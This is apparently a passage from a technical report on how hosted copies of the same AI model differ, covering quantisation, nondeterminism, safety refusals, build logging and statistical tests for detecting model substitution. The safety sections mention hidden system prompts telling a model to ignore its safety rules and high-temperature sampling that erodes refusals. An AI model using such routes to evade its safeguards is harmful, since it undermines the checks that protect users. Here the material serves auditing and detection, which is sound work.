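OpenRouter, which has no model of its own in this comparison, sees a similar pattern in customer traffic. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reports that hosts of the same model differ significantly more in their tool calls than standard benchmarks would suggest. OpenRouter responded with Exacto, a service that sends requests to hosts with good records. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, reports that in the first two days of an automatic version, the rate of faulty tool calls fell from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

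The drop in tool-call errors is decent evidence that some hosts are consistently worse. OpenRouter chose hosts partly by their past tool-call errors, so some drop was to be expected, but choosing this way wouldn't have helped if the differences between hosts had been pure noise. However, two days is a short period, and the mix of requests may have changed.

### Quantisation

The evidence that quantisation causes the differences between endpoints is weak, although customers often blame it first. Three endpoints serve GLM-5.3 Flash with four-bit weights, half the precision of the reference, and they scored between 97.2 and 104.2 on the index. The one four-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open also matched its 16-bit reference. Oliva reports that quantisation alone had no measurable effect on tool calls and considers parsers the more common cause. With a margin of about four points, the index could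 still miss a small loss.

A more targeted test found hints of a difference. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compares two four-bit endpoints for GLM 5.2 with the developer's own eight-bit endpoint, on 30 hard mathematics problems with three attempts each. The four-bit endpoints solved 82 and 85 out of 90, against 88 for the eight-bit one. Their answers were also about 6% to 7% longer, and in five attempts they reached the limit of 65,536 tokens without giving an answer. The eight-bit endpoint didn't do this in its 90 attempts, but it had done so on 4 of the 45 candidate problems from which the investigators chose the 30.

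None of this is conclusive. Even if the 90 attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 82 against 88 about one time in ten. The difference in runaway answers, which the investigators had named in advance as their main outcome, wasn't statistically significant. The investigators also used only problems that the eight-bit endpoint had already solved once, which favoured that endpoint. The endpoints differed in host as well as precision, so a fault in the hosts' other software could look like an effect of quantisation.

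The researchers partly addressed that last problem by repeating the test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer trained to run at four bits. One host served both models, and its copy of V4 Flash showed no clear change in answer length. This suggests the trouble lies in compressing a model after training rather than in low precision in general.

### Sampling defaults

The index can't detect differences in sampling defaults, because Artificial Analysis sets the temperature itself. Customers complained to Moonshot AI of odd benchmark scores for its models, and the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot AI now forces a temperature of 1.0 in the model's thinking mode. It doesn't report how many points the wrong settings took off the scores.

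Epoch AI's measurements suggest that the choice of prompt and temperature often has little effect on scores. It ran gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. Repeating the test with the same prompt and temperature produced a similar spread, so the settings may have made no difference.

### Bugs that reach only some users

The comparisons so far treat each endpoint as one unit, but requests to the same endpoint can reach different kinds of servers. In August and September 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong kind. Early on, when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, an evaluator who sent 250 questions over independent connections would have hit the wrong servers about twice, too few to lower the score by a full percentage point. Yet Anthropic estimates that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one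 message go to the wrong kind of server while the fault lasted. The share of requests affected also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and was below 0.0004% on Google's.

An even harder fault to catch was a compiler bug that sometimes made Anthropic's servers drop the most probable next word from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. In the simple model of a test result, this is a build effect that looks like trial noise.

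Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes a benchmark less sensitive to faults.

### Whether the gaps close with time

Hosts often have trouble with new models and fix the problems later. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and within days Artificial Analysis had compared its hosts on a mathematics contest, the 2025 AIME, with 32 runs each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts reached 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure got 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, got 36.7%.

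Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and always used the medium setting. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure had reached 93.3% too. Clark reports that the gap between hosts had narrowed considerably by September.

In the index of November 2026, when the model was 15 months old, five of its 16 endpoints were still below the reference, one of them at 78.2. The hosts' earlier scores had converged on a mathematics contest, while the index also tests tool calls and long documents. A model's age is evidently a poor guide to how well its hosts serve it, since all 22 endpoints for the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 matched their reference. Its name suggests a release in mid-October, at most a few weeks before the measurements.

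### How much one endpoint differs from itself

A single endpoint can also give different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most services choose words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to prevent that by making the model always choose the most probable word.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a hosted model's results repeatable in practice. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks at that setting. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs of the same test.

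The 2024 preprint *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* reports a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. The best possible score counts a question as correct if the model got it right in any of ten runs, and the worst possible score counts it only if the model got it right in all ten, so the gap is not a difference between two runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, Mixtral-8x7B got 75 right at least once but only three right every time. On the same questions, GPT-4o got 88 right at least once and 44 right every time. GPT-4o was almost perfectly stable on a set of logic puzzles.

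A probable cause is the way servers combine requests. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server processes several customers' requests together, and how it groups them can affect the order of addition. As with quantisation, a tiny change can lead the model to choose a different word, which can then change the rest of the answer. Atıl and colleagues couldn't inspect the hosts' servers and offer this kind of explanation as speculation. But when they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without such optimizations, it gave the same results every time.

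The models in that study are old, and *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) lists newer methods that reduce the problem by addressing its causes. But the study also found that longer answers were less stable, and current reasoning models write much longer answers.

A swing of up to 15% within one endpoint is larger than many of the differences between hosts. For instance, the GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints that reasoned less were seven points below their reference on HLE-250. One run of each could easily have hidden or reversed that gap. Ten runs reduce the average margin on that test to ±1.6 points, which is small enough to detect it.

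### Safety

Evaluators have measured accuracy across hosts far more than safety. The Endpoint Accuracy Index contains no safety test. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But its announcement describes a comparison of models and doesn't mention endpoints.

The most detailed evidence that the same weights can be more or less safe in different setups comes from medicine. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. Radiologists had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one of these was a high-risk error. If the model also answered consistently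 when asked the same question repeatedly, the researchers counted the error as dangerous overconfidence.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| With a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| With articles from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
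| With a report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| With as much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Across the 34 models and six conditions, Wind and colleagues found that the condition accounted for 43% of the variance in accuracy, 45% in high-risk errors and 38% in dangerous overconfidence. The model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, accounted for only 9%, 8% and 17%. They conclude that clinical safety is better understood as a property of the deployment than of the model's family or size.

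The numbers support a weaker conclusion. First, models differ in more than their family. The 34 models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and size differences within a family fall into the unexplained remainder, which is about as large as the share attributed to the condition. Second, two of the six conditions come close to giving the model the answer. Excluding them reduces the variance of the six average accuracies in the table from 88 to 4, and the variance for high-risk errors from 16 to 1. Most of the "deployment" effect comes from giving the model an expert's explanation to read, which Wind and colleagues describe as an upper bound and not something a hospital could deploy.

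Accuracy and safety didn't always improve together in the study. Moving from a single search to a multi-step search raised average accuracy by about two points, but dangerous overconfidence also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%. An endpoint that matches its reference on accuracy could therefore be less safe, and only a safety test would reveal it. The study doesn't show how often this happens between commercial hosts, because the researchers ran all the models locally and changed only what the models were given to read.

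Most direct comparisons of hosts on safety are partial. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a personal blog post, reports that deployments of gpt-oss-20b sometimes differ by ten percentage points or more on security evaluations. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of excessive refusals by image generators, found a significant difference between OpenAI's DALL-E 3 accessed through the API and through ChatGPT, and gives separate results for each.

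Such differences could arise from sampling settings, which can matter more for refusals than they seem to for accuracy. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines prompts that a model refuses when it always picks the most probable word. At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of the responses departed from that refusal within the first four tokens, and about half of those no longer began like a known refusal. Not all of them would go on to give harmful help, and 2.0 is far above the usual defaults, so this is closer to a stress test than a forecast for ordinary hosts.

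Refusals also vary from run to run. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) scored the harmfulness of repeated answers to the same prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical standard deviation for a single prompt was 0.21 for a small DeepSeek model based on Llama, and 0.05 for gpt-oss-20b. Comparing two hosts of the DeepSeek model on one answer per prompt would therefore be unreliable, though the problem would be much smaller for gpt-oss-20b.

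Hosted copies can also differ in their filters. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that the odds of a refusal on biological research prompts were 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with those of other companies. It attributes this gap to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters before or after the model, and not to the weights alone. If another company served the same weights with different filters, the refusal rate could be very different.

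The definition of a refusal can depend on the endpoint. For DALL-E 3, *OVERT* counted error messages from the API as refusals, but looked for refusal wording in ChatGPT's replies. Counting errors as refusals is reasonable when they come from a safety filter. But if a host times out or returns errors under heavy traffic, the same rule would count each of those failures as a refusal, and the least reliable host could get the best safety score.

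## Establishing which build each unit runs

Investigators could explain many of the gaps between hosted copies because they knew what at least one copy was running. Artificial Analysis had its own reference deployment, and the engineer who repaired Kimi K2 on vLLM could read vLLM's code. An evaluator who rents a car or buys access to an endpoint starts with less information. Some units display their build, and the evaluator only has to record it at the right times. For others, the evaluator must infer from the unit's behavior whether it matches a known copy.

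### Keeping a build log

The procedure has five steps.

1. Read the version from the unit itself. A rental listing or an owner's memory shows only what the car ought to be running. The tester should photograph the software screen and note the date. The 2020 Tesla study contains two contradictory lists of which car ran which release, and photographs would have settled the matter. For an endpoint, the nearest equivalent is the model name that comes back with each answer, plus a version code if the provider returns one.
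2. Record the version before and after every session. One of the cars in the Tesla study changed releases between its highway and track tests. If a car shows the same release before and after a session, it almost certainly ran that release throughout. Runs that last for days need readings in between as well.
3. Block updates where possible. On a car, the tester can decline to install them. The exception is a release that fixes a safety fault in a car that people will drive on public roads. The tester should install that one and start a new session. Customers can't block updates to an endpoint, but they can request a snapshot instead of an alias, name one provider, turn off fallbacks and finish the trials quickly.
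4. Log the settings and the hardware. For a car, this includes the onboard computer, the acceleration mode and the assistance features that are turned on. For an endpoint, the evaluator should send every setting explicitly, so that the provider's defaults can't fill the gaps. For a robot, the evaluator can save a copy of the configuration file. If something can't be found out, the log should say "unknown", because a blank could also mean that nobody looked.
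5. Discard or label trials during which the build changed. If the readings before and after a session differ, the update could have happened at any point in between, so none of the trials clearly belongs to either build. One extra reading halfway through would save half of them. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing any results, since it is easy to find reasons to discard an inconvenient session afterwards.

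Each column in this table is one row of a log, turned on its side to fit. The entries are invented.

| Field | Car | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Model 3 (2022), car B | gpt-oss-120b at Host A |
| Session | 12 May 2026, 09:10 to 11:45 | 12 May 2026, 09:00 to 09:50 |
| Build before | 2026.8.6.1 (photo 31) | "gpt-oss-120b", no version code |
| Build after | 2026.8.6.1 (photo 58) | "gpt-oss-120b", no version code |
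| Hardware | Hardware 3, rear-wheel drive | unknown |
| Precision | not applicable | four-bit, according to the host |
| Settings | Autopilot on, chill mode | temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, output limit 32,000 tokens, no system prompt sent |
| Updates | one offered, declined | provider named, fallbacks off |
| Harness | test protocol 3 | test code version 1.4 |
| Check against a known copy | none | 250 requests, no difference found |
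| Status | keep | keep, build unconfirmed |

For endpoints, the evaluator should also save the complete reply to every request. Li and colleagues found that some providers returned a success code with a reply that was empty or contained an error message. An evaluator who logged only the code would count those failures as answers.

### Software numbers under UN Regulation 156

Many cars have an identifier besides the release number, called the RXSWIN, which UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software updates provides for. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, for example, so the R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's steering approval. A tester can read these numbers through the car's diagnostic port. A manufacturer that doesn't store them on the car has to declare the software versions to the approval authority instead.

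An RXSWIN is too coarse to replace the release number in a build log. The manufacturer must change it only when an update affects the car's approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN can run different releases. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the exact software versions behind each RXSWIN. A tester could use that register to find out which release a car runs, but it is meant for the authorities, not for someone renting a car. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, so a car rented in North Carolina may not have an RXSWIN.

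### Why a model name is not enough

Li and colleagues separate claims about a hosted model into three levels. A claim about the checkpoint concerns the exact weights the developer released. A claim about the variant concerns a named version, such as the "thinking" version of a model or a dated release. A claim about the family covers a group of related models, such as everything called Qwen.

A model name identifies the variant at most, and only if the provider is telling the truth, so Li and colleagues avoid claims about checkpoints. They were mostly measuring speed, price and reliability, and knowing the variant is usually enough for that. A safety evaluator who wants to apply the developer's published results to an endpoint also needs to know which checkpoint it runs and what software surrounds it.

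Their full description of a service is S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t), where the letters stand for the variant or checkpoint label, the provider, the programming interface, the context limit, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. This is a good checklist for the log, but it has no separate entry for the system prompt, the filters or the precision, so two services could match on all eight items and still run different builds.

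Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using public documents and ordinary API access up to about May 2026. All nine offer model names that include a version or date. Five document a way to request a fixed snapshot, and two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Only Anthropic names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report. None gives outsiders a way to verify that they are using the system described in its report.

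OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offered snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report doesn't connect the two sets of names, so a customer can't tell which snapshot produced the safety scores. Abraham and Bucknall give even Anthropic only partial credit. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final snapshot, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

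A chatbot's build is even harder to identify. None of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. An evaluator who tests through the chat window can therefore record the date and the family name, but not the snapshot.

The release behind an alias can change many times. DeepSeek has offered the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, and over nineteen months it pointed to ten documented releases in turn. DeepSeek published the changes, so an evaluator who had logged the date of each test could work out afterwards which release it had used.

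Fixed identification is technically feasible, because the hosting company Replicate already offers it. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from its files, so changing even one character gives a different code. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an evaluator can record a hash and return to the same package months later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the package the hash refers to, but an accidental or routine change would no longer go unnoticed.

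### Model equality testing

If an evaluator can't read the build, the next best option is to test whether the endpoint answers like a copy whose build is known. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. The known copy can be a reference deployment or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

1. Send the same prompts to both copies, several times each and with the same settings. Gao and colleagues used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked the models to continue them. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each copy, with up to 50 tokens per answer.
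2. Measure how similar the answers are. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token, and divide by the length.
3. Combine these similarities into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce an MMD that large.

The formula for the third step is:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two different answers from the reference, and z and z′ are two different answers from the endpoint. k is the similarity function from the second step, and E is the average over all such pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both copies run the same build, answers from different copies should be about as similar as answers from the same copy, and the result should be close to zero.

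Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 34%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 29%. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06.

To see whether an MMD of 0.06 is large, the evaluator can use a permutation test, which pools all 500 answers, divides them at random into two new sets of 250, and recalculates the MMD. If the builds are the same, it doesn't matter which answers are labeled "reference" and which "endpoint", so random divisions should give values similar to 0.06. If only 12 of 1,000 random divisions give 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.012, which is fairly strong evidence that the builds differ.

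Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by lowering the precision or by adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). The median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%, but it depended heavily on the model. The test detected an eight-bit copy of Llama-3 8B 79% of the time, but an eight-bit copy of the newer Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

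"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports a test of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run in the summer of 2024. The test compared each endpoint with two references, one at full precision and one at 16 bits, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Every Together AI endpoint passed. Percy Liang, a coauthor, cofounded Together AI, and the paper states that the company didn't see the results before publication. The hosts have had more than two years to change their software, so the results may be out of date, but they show that such differences were common.

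Amazon's copy of Llama-3 8B passed the test on the Wikipedia passages and on coding problems but failed it on general instructions. An evaluator should therefore include some prompts from the planned evaluation, because a match on encyclopedia text may not hold for other tasks.

### Newer tests for a single comparison

If a test repeats a few prompts many times, a dishonest provider could recognise the pattern and send those requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt to the endpoint only once. They use 100 questions from real conversations, which look like normal traffic.

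For each question, they also collect 100 answers from a reference deployment. They score every answer by how low its tokens typically rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens. Then they rank the endpoint's answer among the 100 reference answers by score. If the builds match, every rank is equally likely, so over many questions about a tenth of the endpoint's answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from this even spread.

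Zhu and colleagues simulated providers who replaced anywhere from none to all of the answers with those of an altered model. Averaged over those shares, their rank test detected a four-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B 39% of the time, compared with 21% for the MMD test. Neither test reliably detected eight-bit copies. Both were much better at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, which the rank test detected at least 86% of the time on average. This is encouraging for safety work, because such a hidden instruction matters far more than a small loss of precision.

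These averages include cases where the provider replaced very few answers, so they understate how well the test works against a complete replacement. A bigger limitation is that the test needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper test that works without the weights if the evaluator has access to one trusted endpoint. The evaluator prompts the model to pick an item from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a color, because models differ in how often they pick each option. The evaluator collects 50 answers to each of five prompts and compares the five tallies with stored tallies from the official service, using the same chi-squared test as the Tesla study. A further formula combines the five p-values into one.

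For the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, a test using 250 requests was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. In these cases, however, the provider had replaced the model completely, which is much easier to detect than a change in precision. An unchanged model could also fail the test if its settings were different. The test can't distinguish between a substitute model, a hidden prompt and some other change in the host's software.

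*KBF* (2026) selects questions at the edge of a model's knowledge that the official service answers consistently. It detected all 155 substitutions in the trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. The evidence for detection is strong, but 16 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

### When honest hosts fail the test

A host can fail such a comparison without having replaced anything. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *API-TAIL* that the developer's own endpoint for one Qwen model applied a "presence penalty", a setting that makes the model less likely to reuse words. When the researchers left such penalties out of their calibration, their test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits.

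Their solution is to compare an endpoint with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of one. They calculate how improbable each answer is under the claimed model and find the temperature that best fits the whole batch. Then they count the answers that remain very improbable. A substitute model tends to produce a few such answers, whereas an unusual setting shifts all the answers a little.

With this calibration, the false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary endpoints. When a provider replaced only one answer in ten, the test used 200 requests and detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It almost never detected the change in one of the other three cases, where Qwen3.8-27B was replaced by its predecessor.

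Mei and colleagues report that the two older tests, MMD and the rank test, never detected a 10% replacement once both were calibrated in the same way. The comparison is a little unfair to the MMD test, which used two answers per prompt instead of ten. It also failed a separate check with ten answers per prompt, though only on two substitute models.

The right calibration depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who suspects fraud should tolerate an unusual temperature or a repetition penalty, but one checking whether an endpoint runs the same build as the reference shouldn't, because settings are part of the build. Most of the four-bit endpoints that Mei and colleagues tried also passed when the answers were short, and an evaluator might well want to detect those. The stricter tests of Gao and of Zhu are better for comparing builds, provided the evaluator sends all the settings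 explicitly and treats a failure as a reason to investigate.

### Watching an endpoint for changes

A unit's build can change after a test finds a match, so the test needs to be repeated. Running a full equality test every hour would cost about $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces this to 14 cents a year.

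One method is to send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares each day's average with the next day's. On small open models, it could detect a single step of further training.

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with open weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They could not confirm most of the suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

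The 37 changes work out at 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an evaluator who tests ten endpoints over four weeks has a roughly even chance of at least one change during the test. This estimate is rough because it treats the changes as independent and assumes that the suspected ones were real. Still, it is a good reason to finish an evaluation within days and to check each endpoint's build at the start and end.

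The method works only if the provider returns probabilities, and just 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses the rounding differences that can change a hosted model's reply even at a temperature of zero. For some prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that the reply varies from one request to the next. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the same token then comes up every time.

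To find such prompts, the researchers send a large number of very short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each to get a baseline, and later send each one three times per check. One prompt would be unreliable because, if two tokens are exactly tied, three replies will be identical a quarter of the time by chance. All five prompts would each return three identical replies in only about one check in a thousand.

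In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, this method identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one and kept the old name. Requests using that name kept working, and only the answers changed. Two other changes may correspond to a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

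Eight changes in 23 days works out to 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the earlier study's rate of 0.86. This suggests that the rate can be higher than 0.86, but it isn't evidence that changes are becoming more frequent, because the two samples differ and the later one favored cheap endpoints.

An evaluator can add this kind of check to an ordinary test run by sending the five prompts before, during and after the trials. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. For the rest, an evaluator can use a repeated equality test instead.

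### What a result does and doesn't establish

Passing an equality test is weak evidence if the test had little power. The MMD test detected the eight-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B 8% of the time, so that copy would pass 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the original. If an evaluator initially thinks that an endpoint is equally likely to serve either version, a pass lowers the probability that it serves the eight-bit version from 50% to 49%. A report of "no difference found" should always include the number of requests and, if possible, the test's power against the changes that matter.

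Harmless prompts also can't reveal every change that matters for safety. If a host adds a filter that acts only on requests about weapons, answers about Wikipedia passages or favorite colors won't change. The comparison has to include some of the requests the filter is meant to catch.

A failed test, however, may have a trivial cause. Zhu and colleagues found an endpoint for Mistral 7B that the MMD test flagged every time. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. One of the 37 changes in the tracking study was probably just as superficial, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

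Differences in wording are only loosely related to differences in quality. In Gao and colleagues' data on coding problems, the MMD between two copies explained about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. Equality tests are therefore best used to choose which endpoints to examine further. If an endpoint fails the equality test, the evaluator should log it as a separate build and run the safety test on it directly.

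### Terms of service

Some providers' contracts may forbid the tests described here. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in some way. Cohere's terms prohibit use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which a company could try to apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

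Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as restrictions, which probably overstates the problem for independent evaluators. A university group with no product of its own is in a much better position under a clause about competing products than under Cohere's. Artificial Analysis and others also regularly publish benchmarks of hosted models, so companies seem to tolerate most of this work.

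Competitors can lose access, however. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for benchmarking in the public interest, with conditions such as open methods and notice to the provider. Without such a safe harbor, an evaluator should read the terms before sending the first request, ask for written permission if the terms mention benchmarking, and file the answer with the build log.

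## Separating the effect of the build from that of the unit

A build log shows which build each unit ran, but if each unit ran only one build, the log can't show whether their results differ because of the build or the unit. The lane-shift test in the 2020 Tesla study is an example of this problem.

| | Is it Car 2? | Does it run release 2020.12? | Does it have the newer chip? | Runs that hit or headed for the cones |
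|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | no | no | no | 0 of 10 |
| Car 2 | yes | yes | yes | 10 of 10 |
| Car 3 | no | no | no | 0 of 10 |

The three yes-or-no columns are identical, so several explanations fit the results perfectly. The release could add 100 percentage points to the failure rate and the car nothing, the car could add all 100, or the release could add 130 while the car takes away 30. No statistical adjustment can distinguish between these explanations.

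Statistical software can hide the problem. Many regression programs drop the later of two duplicate columns, which assigns the whole difference to whichever factor the analyst entered first.

The tester has to change the plan instead. Here are four plans that would help, for four cars and two builds:

| Plan | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | old and new | old and new | old and new | old and new |
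| One build on all units | new | new | new | new |
| Nested | old | old | new | new |
| Before and after, with controls | old, then new | old, then new | old | old |

The options are listed roughly in order of strength, but the best choice also depends on the question. For example, running one build on all units gives a clean comparison of the cars but no information about the software.

### Crossed designs

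In a *crossed design*, the tester runs several builds on each of several units. The engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, calls a plan that includes every combination a full factorial design.

It separates the build effect from the unit effect, and with repeated trials it can also show whether a build affects some units more than others. Suppose two cars fail a test at these invented rates:

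| | Old build | New build | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, older chip | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Car B, newer chip | 12% | 14% | +2 points |

The new build raises the failure rate by 16 points on average, but neither car's change was close to that average. The 28-point difference between the two changes is more useful because it suggests that the new build has a problem with Car A or its chip. None of the other three plans would show this as clearly.

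A crossed design relies on a unit being otherwise the same after it switches builds. Its main drawback is the number of combinations. Testing two settings each for the release, chip, drivetrain, acceleration mode and recent charging would take 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 320 runs at ten runs per combination. NIST advises against full designs with five or more factors and recommends running a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations instead.

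Smaller crossed designs are practical. In *Continuous Mobile Manipulator Performance Measurement Data*, Aboul-Enein, Medeiros and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm on a mobile base that had to locate small reflective targets. They ran two search programs at two driving speeds on two sides of the test apparatus, eight combinations in all. This design can separate the effect of the program from the effects of speed and side. It can't show whether another robot of the same type would give the same result, because they crossed the software with test conditions rather than units.

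### One build on all units

If every unit runs the same build, a difference between units can't come from the software version. This is usually the easiest plan, since the tester only has to wait until all the cars have the same release or copy the same files to all the robots. Cars 1 and 3 in the Tesla study ran the same build on the track, so the 10-foot gap between their alarm points is more informative about differences between units than any result from Car 2.

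The plan assumes that the build log is right and that the units would compare the same way on other builds. In the invented table above, a tester who used only the old build would have found the two cars almost equal and missed the problem with Car A.

### Nested designs

In a nested design, each unit runs only one build, but each build runs on several units. The differences between units on the same build show how much units vary, and the tester can compare that variation with the gap between builds.

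Suppose three cars on the old build fail 8%, 10% and 15% of their runs, and three cars on the new build fail 22%, 25% and 31%. The averages are 11% and 26%. If the build made no difference, the three cars on the new build would still be the three worst of the six about one time in 20. Testing more cars would lower that chance much more than adding runs per car.

The cars on the new build may differ from the others in more than their software. According to *Software Updates*, a page of Tesla's Model 3 manual, Tesla decides which cars receive a release, and when, based on factors that vary by release. Owners can also choose between "Standard" and "Advanced" settings, and "Advanced" brings more releases. The cars with the newest software might therefore have newer chips, or owners who treat their cars differently. The tester can reduce this risk by matching the two groups on model year, chip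 and drivetrain.

A nested design needs more cars than a crossed one, but it doesn't require changing the software on any car. That makes it the most realistic plan for someone who rents cars from strangers.

### Before and after, with a control unit

A tester who can't assign builds can still measure an update as it arrives. Two cars start on the same build. The tester measures both, lets one car update, keeps the other on the old build as a control, and measures both again. With invented failure rates, the result might look like this:

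| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated car | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Control car | 12% | 17% | +5 points |
| Estimated effect of the update | | | +10 points |

The control car didn't update, so its five extra points must come from something else, such as worse light or a small change in the position of the cones. If the same thing also added five points to the updated car's rate, the update accounts for the other ten. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares each car with itself, so permanent differences between the cars, such as a slightly weaker camera, cancel out.

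The method assumes that both cars would have changed by the same amount without the update, but "the same amount" can mean the same number of points or the same factor. The control's failure rate rose by five points, which is a factor of 17/12, or about 1.42. If the updated car's rate had risen by that factor without the update, it would have reached 14.2%, and the effect of the update would be 10.8 points. This is close to the effect calculated using points because the cars started at similar rates.

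If the control is badly matched, subtracting its change and scaling by its change can give opposite results. Suppose the updated car's failure rate rises from 10% to 25% while the control's rises from 2% to 7%. Subtracting the control's 5-point rise leaves an effect of +10 points. But the control's rate rose by a factor of 3.5, which would have taken the updated car from 10% to 35%, so scaling makes the update seem to have lowered the failure rate by 10 points. The tester should choose a control that performs much like the updated car did before the update.

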